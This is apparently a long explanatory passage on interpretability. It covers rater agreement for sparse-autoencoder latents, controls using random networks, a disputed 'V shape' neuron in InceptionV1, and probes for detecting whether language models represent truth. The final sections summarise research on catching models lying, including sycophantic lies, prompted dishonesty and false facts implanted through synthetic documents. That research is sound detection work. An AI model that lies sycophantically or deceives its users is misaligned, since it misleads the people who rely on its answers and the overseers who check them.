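In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to train sparse autoencoders with less splitting and absorption, and used GPT-5-mini to check that the latents were still interpretable. They recruited three annotators to test whether the model was a fair substitute for people. The annotators and the model read texts that activated a latent, summarized what the texts had in common, and used their own summaries to predict whether the latent would fire on 15 new texts. Each annotator made 450 predictions across 30 latents, and on average 97.3% of them matched the model's. But the correlation between the annotators' scores (the share of predictions that were correct) and the model's averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

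An invented example with ten latents shows how both figures can be true. The table gives the number of correct predictions out of 15 for each latent.

| Latent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Annotator | 14 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 14 |

Suppose the two interpreters differ only on one prediction for each of latents 1, 4, 7 and 10. They match on 146 of 150 predictions, or 97.3%, but the correlation between their scores is only 0.67. All the scores lie between 13 and 15, so changing one prediction moves a score by half the range. If the scores had run from 0 to 15, the same four differences would have hardly affected the correlation. The real scores were probably bunched similarly, since the average for most of the autoencoders in the main experiment was between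 0.91 and 0.93.

The match rate is also high because many predictions are easy. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the latent responds to words for round shapes, and 9 of the 15 new texts contain no such word. GPT-5-mini therefore looks like a good substitute for a person in predicting whether a latent fires, but a less reliable one in ranking latents by how interpretable they are.

### Ratings with no second rater

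Some well-designed rating studies don't measure agreement. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared standard autoencoders with a new type that computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Five raters judged 150 latents from the language model Pythia 2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma 7B. They saw the latents in random order, without knowing which type of autoencoder each came from. For each one, they wrote an explanation if they could find one, and answered yes, maybe or no to whether the latent was interpretable.

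With no counted as 0, maybe as 1 and yes as 2, the new type scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that its latents were at least comparable to the standard ones, but not that they were definitely more interpretable. Blinding kept the raters from favouring the new type, and each rater judged latents of both types, so a generous rater would have raised the scores of both. However, each latent apparently had only one rater, so we can't tell whether a second person would have written the same explanation or given the same answer.

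### How interpreters can agree on a mistake

Jin and colleagues' figures also imply that people and the model made many of the same errors. In the main experiment, about 92% of GPT-5-mini's predictions were right for the types of autoencoder in this check. If that also held for the 30 latents, about 8% of its predictions were wrong, but the annotators disagreed with it on only 2.7%. Each prediction is yes or no, so an annotator who agreed with a wrong prediction was also wrong. Both were then wrong on at least 5% of the predictions, or about two thirds of the model's errors. If an annotator and the model had each been wrong 8% of the time independently, both would have been wrong on only about 0.6%.

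One likely reason is that the annotators and the model had seen the same activating texts, so anything missing from those texts would mislead all of them. Another possibility is that some latents fire in ways that no short description captures.

Interpreters can also share naming habits. For *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe latents and neurons and rate their interpretability from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. The raters, whom the paper calls crowdworkers, were machine learning researchers from a Slack channel. They often labelled units by topic, such as "text about politics", and ignored grammar, such as whether the words were plural nouns. They did this even though they could also see which next words became more or less likely with the unit removed.

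Some of these latents came from circuits that make a verb agree with its subject in number, so topic is irrelevant to them. Suppose such a latent fires on "senators", "voters" and "taxes", and three raters label it "politics" while a fourth labels it "plural nouns". The fourth is right but would look unreliable because the other three agree. Marks and colleagues expect that a random sample of people would have given more varied answers than the study's raters did, so the raters' agreement may partly reflect a common background.

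A model trained on human labels may pick up the labelers' habits. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, a 2022 paper on captioning neurons, reports human descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven image models. For each unit, three Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a sentence summarizing the highlighted regions in the 15 images that activated it most. The researchers compared the captions using BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning and gives identical sentences a score close to 1. Average agreement between workers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the image model.

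The researchers then trained a captioning model on these descriptions and tested it on networks held out of its training. On four such networks, its captions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the human ones, whereas the workers' agreement with one another was between 0.17 and 0.27. The comparison may not be exact, because a caption scored against three others can get credit for the closest. A trained captioner could also do well by learning to write a typical caption. In the tests, its captions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people, and used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600. A short, ordinary caption resembles many others, so a model can agree with people better than they agree with one another without having learned anything more about the unit.

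### Good scores for an untrained network

A description can also be accurate, and convince every judge, without showing that the network learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version had Pythia's weights from before any training. Two others had random numbers of similar size in place of the trained weights, though one of these kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens.

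Heap and colleagues took 100 latents from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random numbers every time the token occurred. Scores then fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect when a latent has no consistent pattern, but not when the network has learned nothing.

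Earlier research had seemed to show the opposite. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that description scores did differ between trained and random single-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random weights in their smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A team studying chess models found that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare, unlike the concepts behind particular words.

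To see what kind of latents a random network gives, they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ · log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activity on its strongest examples. If a latent fires only on "Lyon", H is 0 bits, and if it fires equally on eight different tokens, H is 3 bits. H tended to be lower in the random networks than in the trained ones, and it rose from layer to layer only in the trained ones. Since random layers still pass on much of their input, a latent can fire only on "Lyon". Interpreters would then be right to agree that the word "Lyon" activates it, but their agreement wouldn't show that the network uses the signal.

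Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient. They recommend routinely comparing them with scores for random networks and measuring how abstract the latents are. They accept that some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the paper under its first title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which is less cautious than the present one. Gerasimov and colleagues' later result with GPT-2 partly answers the problem, because reappearance across runs distinguished trained weights from random ones when the scores did not.

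### Disagreements that don't matter

The low agreement between the Mechanical Turk workers makes their captions look worse than they are. For one unit they wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". The first two are close to synonyms, since birds are animals, and the third only adds detail. A score based on wording will be low for all three.

We can tell whether a disagreement matters by turning each description into predictions. All three captions imply that the unit will respond to a picture of a horse's thigh. Only the third implies that it will not respond to a picture of hooves, so a few such pictures would settle this small disagreement. The workers' captions for another unit conflict more seriously: "red objects", "bright red and yellow objects" and "bright glowing areas that include yellow". A dull red brick should activate the unit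 according to the first caption but not the third, and the reverse is true of a yellow lamp.

The 12 latents on which Liu and colleagues' researchers disagreed could include disagreements about how to apply the labels as well as disagreements about how a latent works. One latent in the study responds to trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading". The team calls this a shift, but someone who thinks of trucks and freight as a single subject might call it equivalent without disputing anything about the latent. Another latent responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". If one researcher sees a real connection between the two and another sees none, they disagree about how the latent works. Unweighted kappa counts both kinds of disagreement the same way.

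### Agreement between independent methods

Suppose a correct label passes a certain test 90% of the time and an incorrect one passes 30% of the time. If we start with even odds that the label is correct, passing the test raises them to 3 to 1. If the label also passes a second test with the same rates, and the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, the odds rise to 9 to 1. But if both tests are raters who see the same examples and always reach the same verdict, the odds stay at 3 to 1. Agreement between methods is usually stronger evidence than agreement between raters because the methods share fewer sources of error.

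Marks and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced biographies, the classifier got the profession right only 61.9% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Someone then read through the latents in its circuit and picked out those that seemed irrelevant to the task, such as one that fires on words about women and promotes "husband" and "née". Removing these latents raised accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

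For comparison, the team chose latents by their measured effect on predictions of gender, using balanced biographies that the human reader didn't have. Removing those latents gave accuracies of 88.5% and 54.3%. A reader misled by a latent's top examples would probably have removed the wrong latents and got a worse result, so the labels were good enough for this purpose. The two methods aren't fully independent, because both started from the same dictionary and would miss anything absent from it. The matching accuracies also don't show that both methods selected the same latents.

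Image models offer a similar case. The neuron-captioning study trained a classifier on pictures, half of which had the correct answer written in a corner, and tested it on pictures with random answers written there. It used its captioning model to find units that respond to text, and removing 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When the study ranked all units in the same way without using the captions, removing units raised accuracy by less than one point. The captions were based only on images that activate the units, not on the effect of removing them.

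Even independent methods can't help us choose between two descriptions that predict the same results for all of them. The experiment with the biographies shows that a latent relates to gender, not nursing, but the result would have been the same whether the latent represents "woman" or "the word husband is coming". For the French unit, we would need to combine tests of when it fires with a test for which the two descriptions predict different results, such as the swap in the story about moving to Paris.

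## The neuron for cats and cars, read twice

*Zoom In*, a 2020 paper co-written by Nick Cammarata, described one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 as responding to unrelated things, including cats and cars. In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, by then at Goodfire, described the same neuron as a detector of V shapes. The network's weights were the same both times, so only the interpreter's questions and standards had changed.

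### The 2020 description

Olah and colleagues reported that neuron 55 in layer 4e, fairly late in the network, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They said it was responding to a cat's eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

They based this on feature visualization, a method that generates a picture that strongly activates a neuron. A program calculates how changing each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. Whiskers and shiny metal appeared in the pictures, so these details do raise the activation. But this doesn't rule out a shared outline, because if a pointed outline and whiskers both raise the activation, the program will draw a pointed face with whiskers.

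Another case in *Zoom In* might have suggested more caution. Some early neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. This contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. These neurons confused the researchers at first, but had a simple content that nobody had thought of in advance.

### The V shape

Cammarata recalls that he had seen the grid of cat and car pictures hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds considering what single thing they might show. He concluded that "it's a V-shape neuron", in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in the newsletter thezvi. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle also comes to a point.

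The neuron's responses to other pictures also fit this reading. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also fires on the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds fox faces and V-shaped flames. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron doesn't fire on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

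The pool table is the most useful of these examples because its corner resembles a cat or a car only in shape. Someone who described the neuron as "cats, cars and similar things" could have expected it to fire on the fox and the bullet train, since a fox has whiskers and a bullet train is a shiny vehicle.

The inhibition by round shapes is also good evidence that the neuron doesn't simply combine signs of cats with signs of cars. If it did, it would be odd for round shapes to inhibit it, particularly as cars have wheels. InceptionV1 replaces negative results with zero, so pictures that inhibit the neuron and pictures that are irrelevant to it both give an activation of zero. To observe the inhibition, researchers have to look at the weighted sum before the cut-off, or add a round shape to a picture that already activates the neuron and see whether the activation falls.

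Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, it now says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share. The first version had said that it was not a cat and car neuron, so this is a substantial concession. The 2020 and 2026 descriptions now give the same main inputs and differ only on whether those inputs have anything in common.

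Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He suggests trying to describe a puzzling neuron without any groups of nouns. Neuroscientists have a similar worry about the brain. In Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang warns that calling something a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can mislead, since people chose the test pictures and may have missed what the neuron responds to most. Wang and Carlos Ponce therefore used the neurons' responses to guide an image generator. A concept may also be unfamiliar to the interpreter. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system, which would look incoherent to a researcher who knew little thermodynamics.

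### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata claims that most apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that responds to one thing begins to respond also to something close to it, and then to something close to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The earlier training formula suggests how this could happen. Suppose the later layers use the neuron's signal on "diy" to predict words about tools and shelves. Those predictions are also useful after "do it yourself", so firing there would lower the loss, and training would strengthen the input weights that make the neuron do so. The neuron would then start firing on new inputs where its existing effect is useful.

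Cammarata trained an improved InceptionV1 in sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300, and reports that the smaller versions had coarser neurons. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars. If superposition explained arbitrary mixtures like cats and cars, smaller networks should have more of them, because they have fewer neurons for their concepts to share.

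He attributes the original network's hard-to-interpret neurons to architectural problems that overloaded its later layers. With a better architecture, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. When he retrained the original architecture and tracked its least interpretable neurons, they expanded to respond to related things rather than arbitrary ones. In the 2020 example that introduced superposition, a car signal seemed to spread over dog neurons in the next layer. He has withdrawn that example because nothing later in the network recovers the car signal from that combination of neurons.

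These results count against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, but they don't show that each neuron has one content. "Diy" shares letters with "iy" and a meaning with "do it yourself", but the first and last items in the chain share neither. They are connected by the order in which the neuron learned them. Suppose the neuron still fires weakly on "Riyadh" after training. A causal theorist may have to include "Riyadh" in the content, which then becomes a list. A teleosemanticist can call that firing an error if training kept the neuron because it was useful for text about home repairs. Someone who looks only at effects may see a single content where the causal theorist sees several, if the neuron promotes the same words in all these cases.

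Cammarata advises accepting that a neuron can have two or three related meanings and describing them as a group. This is reasonable for someone mapping a network, but it changes the criterion for counting a neuron as having one meaning, and the published percentages depend on that criterion.

### Three percentages

| Model | Year | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | neurons judged interpretable, out of 307,200 | 1.7% |
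| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range, so a neuron in Qwen3-32B can count twice. About another 7% of the poles had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

The two figures for GPT-2 XL are the more instructive comparison because the network did not change between 2023 and 2026. The difference is too large to be chance, since a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The later audit used much better AI tools and a different test. The 2023 project scored each description by how well it predicted activations on new text, whereas the 2026 audit checked whether a neuron had one main meaning. A neuron that fires mostly on French cities, but with a strength that no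 short description predicts, could fail the first test and pass the second.

The comparison with Qwen3-32B also changes the model and the unit of counting. Mowshowitz, who thinks the essay is good work, points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

An earlier study, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, reports that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis about what activates a neuron for 35% of ordinary neurons. Changing the function that the neurons compute raised this to 60%, possibly by making other features harder to find. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on a rubric for interpretability, which meant that the rater could form no hypothesis about it. This is compatible with the 35% figure, because if people can form a hypothesis for only 35% of neurons, they can form none for the median neuron.

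Cammarata says much of this in a note on the 90% figure. The share depends on how deep in the network the neurons are, how many weak activations the audit includes, and how "one thing" is defined, for instance whether it covers closely related idioms in two languages. The figure would rise to about 97% if two related jobs counted as one, and fall, perhaps by a lot, if every small offshoot counted as a separate job. He doesn't consider a single score very important and says he kept one because early reviewers felt unanchored without it.

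The note also describes the opposite error, in which an automatic tool assigned several unrelated functions to a neuron for the Titanic. In many of those cases, the neuron was firing where the next word was "boat", but the tool did not detect this because it used only the preceding text. As with the "John" neuron, some apparent mixtures disappear once interpreters consider what comes next.

### Nanda's objections

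Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The looseness matters because an inventive interpreter can connect almost anything. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, imagines a neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then explains that all of these come from Italy. The example is meant to show that a network's categories can make sense without being ours. But Italy produces so many things that a random list of goods would often pass the same test. "Made in Italy" would be a good description only if German sports cars and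 New Zealand kiwifruit didn't activate the neuron.

One of Cammarata's real examples raises the same question. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses containing base64-encoded text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but the addresses decoded to "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". The more often encoded addresses contain "pr" words, the less impressive this result is. A fair control would be to decode a random set of addresses and search them equally hard for a connection.

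Nanda's other objection is that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but even with correct labels for both neurons, we wouldn't know what later layers do when the two fire at once.

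Labeling every neuron in even a small group is harder than one might expect from the 90% figure. Goodfire changed Qwen3-32B's answer about *The Lion King* by removing 18 neurons. If each neuron in a group of 18 had an independent 90% chance of having one main function, the chance that all 18 did would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. The real chances are probably not independent, and researchers may find it easier to label the neurons that matter most for an answer. But a safety case that depends on every neuron in a circuit needs a per-neuron rate far above 90%.

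*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's and Cammarata's figures can both be true, because knowing a neuron's main job is a small part of knowing how the network computes with it. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some enthusiasts have taken the claims too far. One OpenAI employee, for example, predicted that people may remember "a major moment in scientific history".

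### One content or a convenient union

The experiments show that neuron 4e:55 fires on cat faces, cat legs, car fronts and several other pointed things, but not on certain rounder ones. They don't show whether "V shape" is the neuron's content or just a phrase that happens to describe most of the things it fires on. Three invented neurons help separate these possibilities. Let V be 1 if a picture contains a V-shaped outline, "cat" be 1 if it contains details such as whiskers, and "car" be 1 if it contains details such as a shiny grille. Otherwise each is 0.

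| Picture | Shape neuron: 3 × V | List neuron: 3 × cat + 3 × car | Mixed neuron: 2 × V + cat + car |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointed cat face | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| car front at an angle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| corner of a pool table | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| round-faced cat | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| car from the side | 0 | 3 | 1 |

On the original grid of cats and cars, all three neurons would look the same. 4e:55's response to the pool table rules out the list neuron. To choose between the other two, we would need to know how strongly 4e:55 responds to the pool table compared with a cat, and whether it responds at all to a round-faced cat or a car from the side. The whiskers and shiny metal in the 2020 visualizations favour the mixed neuron, and so does the revised essay. If 4e:55 is a mixed neuron, "V shape" is its best short description, but a full description would also include the details Olah and colleagues noticed.

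Someone who prefers a list can lengthen it to "cats, cars, pool-table corners and bullet trains", which is the disjunction problem again. The longer list fits every picture already seen but, unlike "V shape", makes no prediction about a paper aeroplane. That is an advantage for Cammarata's reading, provided that people make the predictions before they see the activations. If somebody thought of pool tables because of their corners and then tested one, the result is a successful prediction. The pool table is much weaker evidence if it was among the pictures that suggested the V, because annotators in the BERT study found patterns in the top examples for random directions as often as for neurons.

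The phrase is also rather loose. A dobermann's head is a long wedge, and if the neuron had fired on one, most of us would have counted it as another V. Hindustan Times writes of "pointy objects", which isn't quite the same, since a needle is pointed but not very V-shaped. The cat legs also need explaining, because two legs that meet at the body make an upside-down V but a single leg doesn't. One remedy would be for several people to rate a few thousand pictures for how V-shaped they are, without knowing the activations. Researchers could then check whether those ratings predict the activations better than ratings for "pointed" or "cat or car" do.

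### Connections and effects

The examples reported by IBTimes UK, Hindustan Times and Head Topics all concern what makes the neuron fire or stop firing. Olah and colleagues went further for their curve detectors, offering seven arguments, three of them about circuits. The incoming weights implemented a method for detecting curves, later neurons used the signal to detect things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals, and a version with weights set by hand behaved much like the original. A comparable case for the V reading would need similar evidence.

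The incoming weights are the easiest to check. A V detector should have strong positive weights from neurons for edges that lean one way on the left and the other way on the right, and negative weights from neurons for circles. If its strongest weights came from neurons for cats' eyes and car windows, its response to Vs would look more like a by-product of having learned those objects.

Researchers could test the neuron's effects by setting it to zero and measuring which classifications get worse. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, including bullet trains, pool tables, and several kinds of cat and car. If the score for the correct category falls on pictures of all of these, the later layers use the neuron as a signal for shape. If it falls only on pictures of cats and cars, the neuron's causes support reading it as "V shape" while its effects support "cat or car", the same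 split as in the French unit.

Cammarata's view of neurons makes this test more pressing. In a passage quoted by Hyperdimensional, he says that he used to think of neurons as nouns but now thinks of them more as control flow, the part of a program that decides which steps run next. On this view, the important thing about a neuron is what it lets through and what it keeps out. "V shape" describes only what activates 4e:55, so by his own standard the description is incomplete until someone has traced what the later layers do when the neuron fires.

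The pose neurons suggest another experiment. If 4e:55 belongs to a family with one neuron for each orientation, like the curve detectors, turning a cat on its side should lower 4e:55's activation and raise another neuron's. That second neuron should also respond to a car and a pool table turned the same way. We would have no reason to expect these results if we described 4e:55 only as a neuron for cats and cars.

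## What to do when interpretations conflict

Two researchers who label a unit differently may not really disagree, because they may have examined different things. It therefore helps to identify the kind of conflict before running new experiments.

| Kind of conflict | Example | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Different units | "French cities" for a latent in one dictionary, "Paris" for a latent in another | Compare the directions and the texts that activate them |
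| Different levels of detail | "A differs from B" and "at least one but not both" | Check whether one description implies the other, and if so keep both |
| Inputs against outputs | "cats" and "affectionate words" | Report both and test how they are connected |
| Different activations or data | "the Titanic" from strong firings, "voyages and steam engines" from weak ones | Test each description on the other's texts and state the range it covers |
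| Different purposes | a label for rough steering and a label for a safety guarantee | Say what each label is for and how often it may be wrong |
| True rivals | "true" and "commonly believed" | Find a case in which they predict different results |

The first checks are usually the cheapest. Comparing two directions takes one calculation, whereas separating true rivals may take a new dataset.

A dispute can also change from one kind to another. If one interpreter claims only that the French unit fires on French cities, and the other claims only that it promotes "France", both are right. They become rivals when each makes a claim about how the later layers use the signal. The swap in the story about moving to Paris would test those claims. Similarly, "cats and cars" and "V shape" differ only in detail until someone claims that whiskers make no difference to the neuron.

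### Separating true rivals

Each interpreter should first write down what the unit will do on particular inputs and what an intervention on it will change. They can then look for a case where their predictions differ. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, when looking at them and weighing them won't help.

Ordinary texts seldom separate two close descriptions, as the "don't stop" neuron showed when "stop" scored highly as its description. Researchers should therefore collect texts on which the predictions differ, usually by varying one property while keeping the other fixed. For "true" and "commonly believed", they need all four of these combinations:

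| | Commonly believed | Not commonly believed |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France | Reno is west of Los Angeles |
| False | Sydney is the capital of Australia | Paris is in Japan |

A dataset of simple facts mostly contains statements like the two about Paris, for which both descriptions make the same prediction. Their predictions differ for the statements about Reno and Sydney. Distinguishing a third candidate, "likely to be asserted", from these two requires a statement like "Paris is not in Japan", which is true and which everyone believes but hardly anyone writes.

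If no input distinguishes between two descriptions of a feature, an intervention might. If no intervention does either, the descriptions fit all measurable evidence equally well, and researchers should report a tie.

### Do language models represent truth?

Some researchers hope to catch a model lying by comparing what it writes with what it internally represents as true. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The probes did well even on topics absent from their training data, and Azaria and Mitchell described them as extracting the model's internal belief.

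Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B and then tested the probes on negated statements. Probes using the model's last layer classified 82.6% of statements about science correctly but only 40.8% of their negations, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 52.6%. One explanation is that the probes had learned to detect familiar associations, such as the one between "the earth" and "orbits the sun", which is present even when the sentence contains "not".

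Collin Burns and colleagues had developed a method that needs no labels. It gives a probe a statement and its negation, and trains the two outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, to make this quantity small:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to both. But a probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it also has a loss of zero. Levinstein and Herrmann found roughly this in the last layer, where the average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and the probe was right only 55% of the time. Burns and colleagues had included a step to hide which sentence was negated, but it didn't work on these data.

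Removing this shortcut would still leave others. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann's rival contents include "true and easily verified online" and "true and socially acceptable to assert". They conclude that logical consistency alone can't identify truth.

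### New datasets and interventions

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used simpler statements, included negations, and also tested the reading "likely to be asserted". Among negated statements about cities, truth had a correlation of −0.63 with the probability the model gave the statement, because the model gives a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and probability conflicted. But in the larger models, probes trained on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish words, so the better probes weren't just detecting likely text.

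Marks and Tegmark next asked the model to label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE", and shifted its activations along a probe's direction to make false statements look true. They measured the effect as

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference between the average activations on true and false statements about cities, including negations, had an effect of 0.85. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe, had an effect of only 0.33, although the two probes had similar accuracy.

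However, the corresponding direction derived from likely and unlikely text had an effect of 0.70. The test used plain statements about Spanish words, for which truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95, so it was a poor test of whether the model was using truth or probability. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

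### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria that a representation should meet, each to some degree, before we call it a belief:

- Accuracy: it is usually right about statements that the model should know.
- Coherence: it respects logic and doesn't change when someone rewords a statement.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
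- Use: the model relies on it, as one would on a belief, to decide what to write.

The early probes showed that accuracy and coherence are each too weak alone. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, since researchers could do little with a representation they had to decode differently for every subject. Use is difficult to test because an honest model and a deceptive one both benefit from true beliefs but write different things. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing the model's practical advice. Researchers could push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and see whether the model now recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain. A change in its advice would be better evidence of belief than a change in its output from "TRUE" to "FALSE".

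Later research has made it less likely that a single direction meets all four criteria. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. From the fourth of 32 layers, probes trained on plain statements about cities scored almost 1 on such statements. But between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements, which means they nearly always ranked the false statement above the true one. In the middle layers they scored well on both kinds. Two teams that disagree about "the truth direction" may therefore have examined different layers, which is a conflict about units. This difference between layers doesn't explain the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they used late layers.

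In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that a probe's output often changed in response to text that should make no difference to a statement's truth. But when they moved the activations for a premise along the probe's direction, the activations for the conclusion moved too, so the model seems to use that direction to draw inferences.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent tests of uniformity. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, also worked on others, such as facts within fiction. They failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user, and when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In the dataset for that last test, true statements count as lies because they violate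 the user's expectations. The probes scored about 0.55 on it, whereas a probe that tracked only truth should score near 0 and one that tracked expectations should score near 1.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Its direction could represent "honest in this conversation", which would fit both the pretended-dishonesty and sycophancy datasets, but training may instead have combined several narrower signals. The direction can't simply represent truth, because it has to rank false statements above true ones when the model is pretending to be dishonest. It also can't represent what the user expects, because in the sycophancy dataset the expected answer is the lie.

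The criteria of uniformity and use also pointed to different directions. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model may encode general truth without using it to produce true answers.

Two other studies count against a single truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that directions for correct answers don't transfer between tasks. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically and have a third signal for statements that are neither.

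### Which content fits best?

There is suggestive evidence against interpreting the direction as "commonly believed". *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that probes did much better on misconceptions than measures based on the model's outputs did. A direction for common belief should do badly on misconceptions, where common belief is wrong. The evidence would be stronger if the probes had been trained only on plain facts, because a probe trained on misconceptions might learn something specific to them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a direction for what people believed in a past era is almost at right angles to the truth direction, but it warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

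Truth probes also follow the model when it is wrong. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in models by prompting them or training them on synthetic documents. The models' activations on these claims came to resemble those on true statements more than those on false ones. This result is consistent with "true" as the content, because a belief can be false. It would also fit "what most of the training text asserts", which is close to how *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the notion of truth that models encode.

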